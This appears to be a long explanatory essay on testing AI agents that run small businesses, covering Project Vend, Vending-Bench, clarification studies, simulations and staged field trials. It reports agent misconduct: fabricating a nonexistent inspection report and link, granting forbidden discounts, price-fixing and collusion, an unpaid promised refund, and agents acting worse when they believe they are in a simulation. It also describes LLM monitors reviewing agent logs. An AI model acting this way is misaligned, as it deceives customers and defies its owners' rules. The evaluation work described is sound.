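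One of Andon Labs' agents, running on a small OpenAI model, did this when a founder asked for the latest monthly safety inspection report on a vending machine. No such report existed. The agent considered asking for the file's name or location, and noted that it couldn't guarantee that a link would be real. It then sent an invented link and a summary of the "report" with typical inspection findings, including sound wiring and minor wear on the cabinet hinges. It decided to comply instead of asking because the founder was persistent, so sycophancy also played a part.

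Earlier studies found the same tendency in other models. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes one study in which agents tended to make up missing details instead of asking for them, and another in which ten models asked too rarely, especially as conversations grew longer. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave three models incomplete office tasks and a tool for asking the user. In 100 sessions per model, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they asked, GPT-5.2 was on average 43% of the way through the work and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 50% of the way through. Newer models may ask more often, but the differences between these three show that asking too rarely isn't a fixed property of language models.

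To measure how much the missing information helped at different times, the same team removed one piece of information from each task and then supplied it at a chosen point, whether or not the agent had asked. The table gives the results for short tasks with software tools. A "goal" is what the agent should produce, and an "input" is the data it should use. A task counts as a success if at least one of three attempts worked.

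| When the agent got the missing information | Success with a missing goal | Success with a missing input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the original instructions | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the work | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Learning the goal early nearly doubled the success rate, while learning it late made no difference. The groups of tasks were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the drop in the middle column is large. Learning a rule late can still help. In one set of programming tasks, agents that learned a missing rule after 90% of the work succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 56% for those that never learned it. For a café, this suggests that the agent should ask what the kitchen can cook before it plans a menu, but that telling the agent about a delivery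 deadline halfway through the week is still worthwhile.

These figures show how much a correct answer helps, not how much it helps to tell an agent to ask. When Li and colleagues made GPT-6 Astra ask the user at least one question before doing anything, its score on the users' versions of the tasks fell from 43.4% to 42.1%. Showing it a profile of the user didn't help much either. Its score fell by 2.7 points on information-finding tasks and rose by 2.8 points on tasks that involved taking an action, though that rise could be chance.

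The questions were part of the problem. In the main experiment, only 24% of the 609 questions that the nine agents asked were about something the user had left out. When Astra had the complete original instructions, requiring it to ask a question lowered its score on action tasks from 58% to 47%, because the simulated users replied with new conditions. The scoring still followed the original instructions, so in some of these failures the agent may have done what the user had just asked. Still, an owner shouldn't expect much from a general instruction to ask questions. A rule about one particular check, such as what equipment a new ingredient needs, at least specifies what the agent should find out.

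Training can also make agents better at judging when to ask. In *CLEAT* (2026), a trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague written instructions. It judged correctly whether a question was necessary in about 84% of cases, including those with complete instructions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) first measures which kinds of missing information affect success in software tasks, then trains agents to ask about those kinds.

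Questions also take up people's time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models one busy person who answers questions from several agents. Each agent can search the records, queue a question, or carry on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. The café agent was in a similar position with its baristas, and could have asked them about the kitchen and dealt with the electricity contract while it waited.

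### Training to please the user

AI companies train their models to help the person they are talking to. In a shop, that person is usually a customer, who wants to pay less. Anthropic suspects that this training causes many of its agents' problems, and compares the agents' decisions to those of "a friend who just wants to be nice".

The best evidence for this cause is that Andon Labs' agents often gave discounts when their instructions explicitly forbade it, which a missing fact can't explain. The company's reminders about profit also support this explanation, because they add nothing to what the agent knows about the shop and probably work by changing its priorities. Anthropic's first agent also raised a price in response to high demand only once, when it increased the price of a type of citrus fruit from $2.50 to $2.95.

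A tendency to please people convincingly explains the discounts and free goods, but it explains the mistakes with stock, such as the eggs, much less well. No customer asked for 6,000 napkins. An agent acting mainly to please people would probably not have messaged baristas at night, and it would have ordered the Irn-Bru that a customer wanted. The agents could also refuse people, as Anthropic's did when asked for sensitive items or dangerous instructions. Every model in these trials had been trained as an assistant, so there is no comparison with one that hadn't.

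### Faults in the scaffold

Some mistakes come mainly from what the software around the model shows it or lets it do. One example is the Slack connection that showed Andon Labs' agents only users' display names. In the first phase of Project Vend, the agent for a time told customers to send money to a payment account it had made up. The software around it allowed this by letting it type payment details from memory. In the second phase, Anthropic gave the agent a tool that creates payment links.

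The owner can test for this cause by giving a careful person exactly what the model received and asking them to make the decision. If that person makes the same mistake, the owner should repair the scaffold before blaming the model.

Owners and developers can take this explanation too far, though. Almost any mistake disappears if the software looks up the cost, checks the deadline and blocks the discount, and an owner may be quite happy with that. But the business then needs less judgement from the model, so the drop in mistakes is weak evidence that the model's judgement has improved.

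### What the changes to Project Vend suggest

Anthropic's changes to its office shop between the two phases are the closest thing to a test of these causes in a real business. The middle column of the table is an interpretation, because Anthropic didn't design the changes to test causes.

| Change | Cause it might address | Effect that Anthropic reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent always sees what each item cost | A missing fact at the moment of setting a price | No separate figure |
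| Records of customers, orders and deliveries | Events lost from the context window | No separate figure |
| Compulsory checks of price and delivery time | Guessing instead of looking | Higher prices and longer waits, both more realistic |
| A chief-executive (CEO) agent | Eagerness to please customers | About 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items, but more refunds and store credit |
| A separate agent for merchandise | One agent doing too many jobs | Popular products, many of them profitable |

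Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among its most effective changes. Before they were added, the agent responded to a request for a new product by quoting a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Anthropic compares the checks to office procedures, which preserve what an organisation has learned from earlier mistakes. Showing the agent the cost of each item and giving it customer records probably helped too, because it would otherwise have had to remember or look up this information.

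The CEO agent was less successful than the drop in discounts suggests. It refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Under its management, refunds tripled and store credits doubled. These can cost more than the discounts they replace. For example, a full refund on a $10 item costs the shop $10 of revenue, while a 10% discount costs it $1. Anthropic gives no dollar totals, so it is unclear whether the shop gave away more or less than before. The company suspects that the business made money in spite of its CEO.

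The CEO agent ran on the same model as the shopkeeper, so it presumably had the same tendency to agree to requests. It told the shopkeeper to include a margin of at least 50% in every price, but then granted most requests for exceptions, so the rule didn't help much. The compulsory checks made the shopkeeper look at a supplier's website, which gave it information from outside the model. An owner who adds a second agent as a safeguard should therefore give it different information, a different model or a limit that it can't waive.

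This evidence doesn't show the effect of each change, because the changes overlapped with each other, with newer models and with rewritten instructions. Some of the improvement had nothing to do with AI. For example, the shop began to make money on certain tungsten cubes more easily after Andon Labs bought a machine to engrave them itself. Anthropic had shops in three cities, so it could have estimated the effect of the compulsory checks, at least roughly, by introducing them in London a month before New York.

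### Rerunning a failed decision

An owner can learn more from a single mistake by replaying the decision and changing one thing at a time. Li and colleagues did this with Astra, adding the user's profile in one set of runs and the compulsory question in another while keeping the tasks and tools the same. A small business can do this on a smaller scale if it has saved the text the model received and can run a copy of the agent whose orders and messages aren't sent.

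Suppose an agent manages a small gym on the third floor of an old building. It buys a 140 kg treadmill and chooses delivery to the street door. The building has no lift, so the treadmill stays on the pavement overnight. The agent knew which floor the gym was on, but nobody had told it that there was no lift. The owner reruns the purchase in four versions, 20 times each. A run counts as a success if the agent asks about access before paying, arranges for people to carry the treadmill upstairs, or picks one that comes in parts.

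| Version | What changes | Successes (invented) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | Nothing | 2 of 20 |
| Fact supplied | The description of the gym now includes "The building has no lift" | 18 of 20 |
| Told to check | "Before buying anything, find out whether it can get to where it will stand" | 17 of 20 |
| Stronger model | A more capable model gets the original text | 5 of 20 |

These results would mean the agent can deal with a missing lift and can find out that it's missing, but doesn't check on its own. The stronger model may be no better, because the difference between two and five successes could easily be chance. The owner should make the check compulsory. Mentioning the missing lift in the gym's description is also worth doing, but it wouldn't stop the agent from buying a massage chair too wide for the door.

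The added fact must not contain the solution, so "The building has no lift" is fine, but "Hire someone to carry the treadmill" is not. In the version with the check, the agent needs someone to ask, and whoever plays the receptionist should answer truthfully without volunteering extra information.

Other patterns would point to other causes.

| Unchanged | Fact supplied | Told to check | Stronger model | Likely explanation | What to try first |
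| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fails | Works | Works | Fails | The agent doesn't look for the fact | Make the check compulsory |
| Fails | Works | Fails | Fails | The agent asks the wrong question or can't get an answer | Put the fact in the site description |
| Fails | Works | Works | Works | The stronger model asks or infers the fact without help | Compare the cost of the check with that of the model |
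| Fails | Fails | Fails | Works | The weaker model can't apply the fact | Use the stronger model for such decisions |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | A wrong goal, a fault in the scaffold, or the wrong missing fact | Read what the model received, and let a person decide for now |
| Works | Any | Any | Any | The mistake was rare, or the replay left something out | Restore the original text and run it more often |

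The problem in the last row is especially likely when the agent's mistake came from forgetting. If the owner replays the purchase with a tidy summary of the shop's history, the agent may see an old order that had dropped out of its context window by the time of the original purchase. The unchanged version therefore has to contain exactly what the model received, including the gaps. If the owner suspects that the agent was trying to please somebody, another useful version would present the same request in a plain order form, without the flattery or pressure.

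The owner should also replay a purchase that was fine, such as a box of towels, to check whether the agent asks unnecessary questions. An agent that asked about the stairs before every purchase would do very well in the treadmill test, but it would annoy the gym's staff.

Reruns work best for a single purchase or reply. Once the agent acts differently than it did originally, the recorded answers from staff and suppliers no longer fit, and someone has to make up new ones. That is manageable for a treadmill, but it would be much harder for the seventeen late arrivals in San Francisco, where the agent's mistakes built up over months and an earlier warning might have changed the employee's behavior.

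## How much can a simulation reveal?

A simulation can test an agent on months of connected decisions. Andon Labs built one shortly before it put an agent in charge of a real shop, so the simulation can be compared with the shop.

### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives each agent $500 and a simulated vending machine with twelve slots, and charges it $2 a day. The agent searches the web for wholesalers and emails them. OpenAI's GPT-4o writes the replies, using real information about each wholesaler, and the goods arrive a few days after an order. A second agent stocks the machine and collects the cash. The main agent can keep notes, which it needs because it sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history (a token is a word or part of a word). A run ends after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The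 score is the agent's final net worth, which is its cash plus its unsold stock at the price it paid.

The simulation uses a formula to calculate how much customers buy. GPT-4o gives each product a normal price, normal daily sales and a sensitivity to price changes. Suppose a drink normally sells ten cans a day at $2, and every 1% added to the price cuts sales by 1.5%. At $2.40, 20% above normal, sales fall by 30%, to seven cans. The formula also accounts for the weekday, month, weather and range of products, and adds some random variation.

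| Who ran the machine | Average net worth at the end | Worst run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| One person | $844 | (single run) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Each model had five runs, and two of the nine models beat the human baseline on average. That baseline is limited because it comes from one person, who worked for five hours through a chat window with no earlier knowledge of the task and completed 67 simulated days. On average, o3-mini kept selling for 86 days, so it finished with more money than the person but gained less per day. The models were also much less reliable than one would expect from their averages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet increased its net worth in only three of its five runs.

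Many of the failed runs in the simulation began with the same small lapse in common sense. On the morning of the delivery date given in the supplier's email, the agent assumed the goods had already arrived, but they came later that day. The second agent then reported that it had nothing to put in the machine. A person would probably have checked again that afternoon. One Claude agent instead decided that the business had failed, announced that it was closing, and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

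The second version of the test lasts a full simulated year and scores only the agent's bank balance. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, it adds hostile suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who want refunds, and Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000. Nobody has published a human run of this version. Petersson (2026), in a talk that shares the paper's title, *Vending-Bench*, ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first, followed by GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5. His chart's scale ends at $10,000, about a sixth of the human estimate. In another version, several agents compete and can email each other. In August, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance there, $11,182, against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The rivals affect each other's sales, so this score isn't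 directly comparable with the others.

Claude Opus 4.8 scored much lower than the older 4.7. Petersson connects this with Anthropic's statement that it had removed a part of the training meant to develop business skills. If he is right, the score depends partly on how much practice a model has had at business, and an owner can't assume that a high scorer will notice a missing stove. Other teams have since simulated supermarkets and online shops. *AutoVend* (2026), which lists several of these tests, points out that final results alone reveal little about why an agent failed.

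### The same shop with real customers

Axel Backlund said in *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast interview, that the first version of Anthropic's office shop used almost the same code as the simulation, with the simulated parts replaced. The office agent lost money. In PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, Lukas Petersson said that the real world was more complex, but that the biggest difference was that live customers could talk to the agent.

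The article says other bots played the customers in the simulation, but the paper describes only the formula. The paper's account supports Petersson's explanation, because customers simulated by a formula can't ask for discounts. Andon Labs had expected the office agent to study which snacks sold well and adjust the range. It hadn't designed the shop for special orders, but people began asking for odd items over Slack, and most of what the company learned came from these requests. "Humans are just out of distribution," Backlund told Latent Space, meaning they behaved unlike anything the agent had encountered.

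The comparison is imperfect because the agent with the best simulated results ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Anthropic's office agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had customers who were unusually keen to trick it. The trials are good evidence that talking to customers matters, but we can't tell from them how much of the loss it caused. Andon Labs could estimate this by adding talkative simulated customers to the old test and changing nothing else.

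### Simulated colleagues and unspoken requests

An office agent also has to deal with colleagues. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a small software company where the agent browses internal websites, writes code and messages coworkers played by language models. Each task has checkpoints where the agent can earn partial credit, as described in *TheMCPCompany* (2025). In the 2025 revision of *TheAgentCompany*, the best agent completed 30% of the tasks. That result is too old to be a good guide to current models, but the design is still useful because a checkpoint can record whether the agent asked a colleague before it acted.

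Such a test shows less about what colleagues resent. The Stockholm café's agent annoyed its barista by messaging him at night. A simulated coworker who is always available and never minds being asked would have answered politely at 2 a.m., and the agent would have received credit on the test.

Some newer tests deliberately leave part of the request unsaid. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) is about requirements that users expect an agent to meet but never state. For example, someone who asks for "Do Not Disturb" during a medical appointment may still want emergency contacts to get through. People might disagree about that example, so such tests need a human baseline to show which expectations most people share.

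*AURA* (2026) used 100 questions, each a simple request with an unstated need behind it. For example, a person who asks where somebody is may want to know whether that person is available. Literal answers scored 0.22 out of 1 for meeting the unstated need. An agent that reasoned and looked things up scored 0.73, and adding a step to work out the user's intention raised this to 0.80. Most of the improvement therefore came from going beyond the literal question, even without the added step. A small language model did the scoring, so the 0.07 gain from that step is less certain than the much larger gain before it.

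### Are simulated people too easy to deal with?

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) described direct comparisons between simulated and real users as scarce. Two studies from early 2026 made such comparisons with tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles customer-service requests for a shop or an airline.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in 165 of these tasks, then had 31 language models play the customers in the same tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers. An owner who trusted the most favourable simulator would expect about 22 failures in 100 conversations, when the rate with people was about 36 in 100.

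The simulated customers made the agent's job easier by being patient and well organised. They tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, whereas a real customer might start by saying only that they wanted to return something. Of the messages from one simulator, GPT-4o, 1% were short and 49% were polite, compared with 29% and 15% of the messages from people.

Making the simulators more realistic was difficult. Zhou and colleagues gave them instructions based on their own findings, which brought some habits closer to those of real people but lowered the overall similarity score from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Four models that other teams had trained to imitate people did make the agent fail more often, but probably because they followed their role poorly.

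τ-bench scores an agent automatically by checking whether the shop's or airline's database ends up in the correct state. People thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the test counted as failures, and were not fully satisfied with 33% of those it counted as successes. The team treats this as a weakness of the automatic score. That is partly right, but customers can also be wrong, because they can't see whether the agent really issued the refund it promised. A test therefore needs both the database check and customers' judgments.

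The error also doesn't always go in the same direction. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people recruited in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's shop tasks. The simulations overestimated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on the hardest ones. The agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulators were least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. An owner therefore can't correct a simulated score by subtracting a fixed number of points.

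Even the people in Zhou and colleagues' experiment were playing a role and had no money of their own at stake, unlike ordinary customers. The team recommends using simulators to compare agents broadly, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people. This seems sensible for a business too. A café owner could run 500 simulated conversations and ask a few friends to act out 30 of them, including some of the hardest.

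### Facts that nobody thought to include

The founders told Latent Space that the café's agent bought a lot of tomatoes two weeks before the opening, and they all rotted. The original Vending-Bench could not have revealed this mistake, because its published rules mention no spoilage and it valued unsold stock at what the agent had paid. Rotten tomatoes would have counted at their full purchase price. In a café simulated the same way, the 120 eggs might even have made money, because GPT-4o would have assigned them a normal price and daily sales, and nothing would have checked whether the café had a stove.

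A simulation contains only the facts its author thought to include. To test whether an agent notices a missing stove, the author first has to think of a kitchen without one. Simulations are therefore better at measuring known gaps than at finding unknown ones.

A simulation can still surprise its author, who chooses the situation but not what the agent does in it. Presumably no one at Andon Labs expected an agent to contact the FBI, and Petersson says the company had not designed its test to produce the price-fixing and lies that appeared in later runs. One Claude agent told a customer that it would refund $3.50 and never sent the money. But if a real kitchen differs from the author's idea of it, the simulation can't reveal the difference.

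One way to reduce this problem is to build the simulation from the records of a real business. Andon Labs did this after one of its radio stations, run by a Gemini model, played the Nazi-era marching song "Erika" at a listener's request. To measure how often this would happen, the company copied the station, including the agent's real history, and repeated the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of the trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. The last two results are reassuring but not conclusive, since a model that plays the song 11% of the time would have about a one-in-twenty chance of not playing it in any of 25 trials.

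However, records also leave things out. When Andon Labs asked GPT-5.5 to justify the café's opening hours, it analyzed the sales and concluded that the hours were ideal because nobody bought anything outside them, even though the café had never been open at other times. Someone who builds a test from business records can make a similar mistake. The café's records may not have mentioned that it had no stove until the baristas complained about the eggs.

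A language model could also invent the scenarios. If you ask it for a typical café, it will probably include a stove, for the same reason that the agent assumed there was one. Asking for 200 ways in which a small café might differ from what a manager expects should work much better. The list would probably include a missing stove, along with many oddities that don't matter. A barista could read it in half an hour and mark the differences that are or could be true of this kitchen.

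A second agent could also change prices, delivery times or the wording of messages until the first one fails. This search could have found Vending-Bench's problem with afternoon deliveries quickly, because the simulation already tracked the time. But the second agent can only change things that the simulation represents. If the simulated kitchen has no list of equipment, the agent can't remove the stove, however many variations it tries.

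These methods would make a simulation broader, but they still depend on somebody noticing how the real workplace differs from the simulated one. A business that can use only one of them should probably start with its own records.

### Agents that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is in a simulation. In one simulated run, Claude Fable 5 considered not paying a customer "since customers are part of the simulation anyway", according to a slide in Petersson's talk. When Andon Labs told a model that it was in a simulation and that its actions affected nobody, the model behaved worse, the founders told Latent Space.

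This makes bad behaviour in a simulation hard to interpret. An agent that cheats imaginary customers might treat real ones fairly, much as most people who shoot characters in a video game are harmless. But this requires the agent to reliably tell simulation from reality, and the founders say they wouldn't bet on that. An agent might also mistake a real customer for a simulated one.

A test of common sense could be too easy if the agent suspects that the kitchen is a test, because it may then look for the trick and ask about the equipment when it wouldn't in real work. This is a guess, since the examples from Andon Labs are about honesty, not stock. An owner could check by comparing how often the agent asks about new products in the test and in its real work. If it asks much more often in the test, the test score is too high.

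Starting a simulation from a business's real records seems to help. Petersson reports that agents in copied businesses show much less sign of suspecting a simulation, especially in the first few exchanges. When he asked an agent in a fresh copy of the San Francisco shop during his talk whether it was in a simulation, it replied that it ran a real store on Union Street. The answer is encouraging, but an agent's description of its situation doesn't prove what affects its decisions. The advantage may also fade as simulated replies replace the real ones, so a copied business is probably better for testing a single purchase than a month of management.

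### What simulations do well

Despite these problems, a simulation can answer some questions that a field trial can't. Most of the original Vending-Bench runs took between five and ten hours and covered weeks or months of trading. The San Francisco shop took from early March to June 22 to produce one history. Over that period its bank balance fell from about $100,000 to $66,612, largely because of rent. The founders told Latent Space that Vending-Bench is also expensive to run with the leading models, but a business can repeat a short test of one decision for much less.

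Repeating a simulation matters because a single run can mislead. If Andon Labs had seen only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best run, it would have concluded that the model was a careful manager that tracked its stock and noticed that weekends were busier. In the shortest run, the same model gave up after about 18 simulated days. There is only one café in Stockholm, so nobody can tell whether its agent's performance is typical.

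A simulation also lets researchers change one condition at a time. Backlund and Petersson varied how much history GPT-4o mini was given, from 10,000 to 60,000 tokens, and found that agents given more performed worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its context window had filled. These results are evidence against the idea that agents fail as soon as they run out of memory, although Backlund later described very full context windows as almost the main lesson of the test. The models are old and the comparison across models covers only nine averages, so the test would be worth repeating with the models that now run cafés.

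Finally, mistakes in a simulation harm nobody. The complaint to the FBI never left the simulation, while the café agent's "EMERGENCY" emails reached real suppliers. So testers can test an agent in situations that would be irresponsible to create in a real business, such as a food-safety alert on a day when half the staff are ill.

### From the egg order to a repeatable test

Once a field trial has revealed a gap, an owner can use a simulation to check whether the next agent has it too. Replaying a single decision, such as the one about the gym's treadmill, helps find the cause of the gap. A lasting test needs a wider variety of decisions because it is meant to predict what an agent will do with products it hasn't bought before.

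For the egg order, the owner would start with the same kind of replay, leaving out the baristas' later complaints about the missing stove. The owner would then describe the mistake without mentioning eggs, by saying that the agent bought something that needs equipment the site doesn't have. This description makes it easier to write other cases.

| Case | Situation | How the agent can find out | What counts as a pass |
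| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The original | Eggs for a kitchen with no stove | By asking a barista | It asks before paying, or drops the eggs |
| Different equipment | Frozen berries, but no freezer | From a photograph of the whole kitchen, or by asking | It checks before paying, or drops the berries |
| Fact already supplied | Smoothie packs, and a complete equipment list with no blender | From the list | It doesn't order the packs |
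| No problem | Eggs for a kitchen with a stove on the list | From the list | It orders a sensible number without bothering anyone |
| Unclear answer | Eggs again, but the barista replies, "Not sure, I only make the coffee" | By asking somebody else | It waits or asks again before paying |
| Different business | Cloth towels for a hair salon with no washing machine | By asking a stylist | It asks how they will get washed before paying |

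The owner can vary other details within each case, such as a bulk discount that ends today, a slow reply or a long conversation about something else just before the purchase. Mixing the cases with ordinary tasks makes it harder for the agent to recognise the test. The simulated barista, like the gym's receptionist, shouldn't volunteer the missing fact. Since simulated people tend to be too helpful, the owner should have a real barista play the part in a few runs and check whether the results change.

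The pass mark should depend on what the agent does before it pays, not on whether it writes in its reasoning that it ought to check the kitchen. In some of the radio trials, Gemini noted the song's history and the need for care, then played it anyway. The owner should also decide in advance how to score a trial order of a dozen eggs. It is reasonable to pass it, because the loss would be small, but to count it separately from runs in which the agent asked.

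The biggest risk is that the owner fixes only the egg problem. To avoid this, the owner should use some of the cases while improving the agent and hold back the rest until the changes are finished. Ideally, someone else writes the held-back cases. The results below are invented, with 20 runs in each column.

| Change to the agent | Eggs, no stove | Cases held back | Stove present |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
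| None | 2 passes | 3 passes | 20 passes |
| "Ask whether there is a stove before buying eggs" | 20 passes | 4 passes | 9 passes |
| "Name the equipment each new product needs and confirm that the site has it" | 19 passes | 17 passes | 18 passes |

The rule about eggs gets a perfect score in the original case but hardly helps elsewhere, and it makes the agent ask about a stove that is already on its list. The more general rule is better, even though it fails once in the original case.

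Even 20 passes out of 20 would leave some doubt, because an agent that fails 14% of the time has about a one-in-twenty chance of passing every run. An agent that fails 5% of the time has about the same chance of passing 60 out of 60. For eggs, 20 runs may be enough, but an owner deciding whether to let the agent order food for people with allergies should want many more.

A case is no longer a fair test once somebody has used it to improve the agent. The owner can keep it to check that the old mistake hasn't returned, but needs a new held-back case to replace it. News sites have also repeated the egg story so often that a future model may have learned the answer in training. Such a model could pass the original case and still make a common-sense mistake in another, such as buying a waffle iron for a counter with no free socket.

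## How should a field trial be set up, and how long must it run?

A simulation leaves out whatever its author didn't think of, so at some point an agent has to try the real job, where its mistakes waste people's money and time. An owner can limit these losses by giving the agent authority in stages. At first it only proposes actions while people keep running the business. Later it acts, but only after a person approves each action. Finally it acts alone, within limits on what it may spend and do.

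Suppose the owner of a guest house with twelve rooms wants an agent to order supplies and send instructions to the cleaners.

| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent proposes and the owner acts | Facts the agent lacks, such as that an outside laundry washes the sheets | How suppliers, guests and cleaners respond to the agent |
| The agent acts with approval | How it deals with real replies, late deliveries and complaints | What would have happened without the approver |
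| The agent acts alone within limits | How often it makes mistakes in ordinary work, and whether it corrects them | What it would do with more authority or in a rare emergency |

Each kind of action can move through the stages separately. Orders for breakfast bread might reach the last stage within a few months, while the agent should probably never do more than propose dismissing a cleaner. FATKID, a firm that runs AI services for restaurants, describes a similar arrangement for a chain of 15 cafés in the United Arab Emirates. Each automated routine needs human approval until someone has validated it, and then runs on its own. Entrepreneur Middle East's *FATKID Partners with Joud Cafe to Deploy its AI Agent* relies on the firm's own account and doesn't include the criteria for validating a routine.

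### Proposals that nobody acts on

Hospitals already test AI systems this way. In a silent trial, a system makes predictions about real patients as they arrive, but the doctors treating them don't see the predictions. *The Silent Trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one for a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction. On older data, the model had an AUROC of 0.90, meaning a 90% probability of ranking a randomly chosen case with an obstruction above one without. On the new patients it scored 0.50, no better than guessing.

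The team found that the new patients differed in age and in which kidney was obstructed, and that the image format had changed. After it corrected for these problems, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further groups of patients. The bad predictions had not affected anyone's treatment. Much like a missing stove, a change of image format is easy for people on site to discover, but the model's developers may not think to mention it.

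At the guest house, the agent would get the same bookings, messages and stock counts as the owner each morning and save its orders to a file. The owner would place the real orders without opening the file. If the agent orders 40 kg of washing powder for a house that sends its sheets out, the owner learns about the gap without buying the powder. The orders may also differ because the agent found a better supplier, so someone other than the owner should judge both without knowing who wrote which.

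Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs similarly suggested, at the conference Lichtenberg covered, that large companies build a "shadow copy" of the company, let an AI run it in parallel and see where it fails. Lichtenberg's article gives no example of a company that has tried this.

A silent stage works less well for decisions that build on each other. If the agent proposes buying 20 towels and the owner buys none, the next day's stock count will show no new towels, and the agent may propose them again. Nobody can then tell whether it forgot its first order or responded sensibly to the stock count. A silent stage is therefore useful for finding missing facts, but it is a poor test of whether an agent keeps track of what it has done.

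### Actions that need approval

Both companies in the vending trials required a person to act before the agent could spend money. An impostor tried to buy MacBooks for $5 each, but none were shipped because a person had to place the order. Andon Labs plans to keep this safeguard for high-stakes actions until it is certain that its models and controls can withstand such tricks.

An approver sees only what the agent submits. Someone who checks every purchase would have stopped the café's order for 120 eggs, but would not have noticed that the agent forgot to order bread. The owner also needs a short list of tasks with deadlines, such as "bread ordered by 2 p.m.", and someone to check it.

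The log should record whether the approver accepted each action unchanged, edited it or refused it, with a few words on why. If the owner changes 40 bottles of shampoo to four and clicks "approve", a log that records only the approval won't show the agent's mistake.

People also stop reading carefully after a hundred sensible requests. To test the approver, the owner can have someone slip in ten obviously bad orders over a month, with none of them able to reach a supplier. If the approver lets four through, they are catching only about 60% of obvious mistakes, and the agent's clean record during this stage is weaker evidence of its reliability than it seems.

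This stage should include some busy days. Petersson told Lichtenberg that an agent is "really good" when it has a single task but gets overwhelmed when people ask for a hundred things in parallel. A guest house that tests its agent only in a quiet February won't learn whether the agent has this problem.

### Authority with limits

The agent's spending limit should depend on how much the owner can afford to lose. If that is $400 and the owner checks the account every second day, the agent may spend at most $200 a day. The limit also has to cover goods that are ordered but not yet delivered, or the agent could place the same order every morning without exceeding it.

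A limit on payments doesn't stop an agent from making costly promises. One vending agent gave a customer called Ben almost $49,000 of store credit without paying out any money. Discounts, refunds, wages and contracts need separate limits. The scaffold should enforce these limits, because the vending agents often ignored written rules against discounts.

Limits also affect what the owner can learn. If an agent can't spend more than $200 a day, the owner won't find out whether it would have bought a $3,000 boiler sensibly. During this stage, the owner can ask the agent to propose such purchases and have a person decide.

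### Who notices the mistakes

Different people notice different mistakes, so a trial needs more than one way of finding them.

Customers notice prices, wrong answers and missing goods, and at Anthropic one noticed that Coke Zero was free in the next fridge. But most dissatisfied customers simply leave, as people looking for lunch did at the Stockholm café. Kenh14 reports that the café's telephone for giving the agent feedback only repeats the opening hours. If that is accurate, complaints reach the barista but not the agent managing the café.

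Deliberate testers find weaknesses that ordinary customers would take years to find. But they get bored, as the staff at Anthropic did, and then incidents fall even though the agent hasn't improved. Testers who want free goods will also look mainly for ways to get the agent to give things away, so they are unlikely to discover that it has ordered washing powder for a building without a washing machine.

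Staff see the goods arrive, so they can notice strange purchases. At the café, these were displayed on a shelf known as the Hall of Shame. Andon Labs credits the baristas with it, while Kajetan Grzelczak told AFP's reporter, Zakavati, that he had made it himself. The shelf was cheap and easy to understand, and it confirmed the company's account of what the agent had bought. But it could only show unneeded goods that had arrived, not missing bread, late-night messages or sandwiches already thrown away. It also had no dates or prices. Staff reports should go to a person rather than the agent, because a barista may hesitate to criticise the manager that plans his shifts.

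Logs can reveal problems that people on site don't see. Anthropic's employees sometimes came in to find that the shopkeeper agent and its CEO agent had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Each message cost money, but no customer would have complained. A full log contains the agent's messages, its actions, any reasoning it writes down and the exact text the model received on each call.

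Nobody can read all of that for long. With seven machines, Andon Labs could still check almost every customer conversation by hand, but not everything else the models produced, so it has other language models read the agents' output in real time. To save money, it gives each monitoring model only a short stretch of messages, and the stretches overlap. If one covers messages 1 to 40 and the next covers 31 to 70, the second includes both a customer's absurd offer in message 39 and the agent's acceptance in message 42.

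Andon Labs acknowledges that these monitors lack context and often can't tell whether an agent is telling the truth. For example, a monitor without access to the orders can't check a message that says "your order has shipped". So the company also exports the history from time to time and gives much longer, overlapping pieces of it to a reasoning model. That should catch more, but even a long piece may not contain both the attendance rules the San Francisco agent wrote and the late arrivals it forgave months later.

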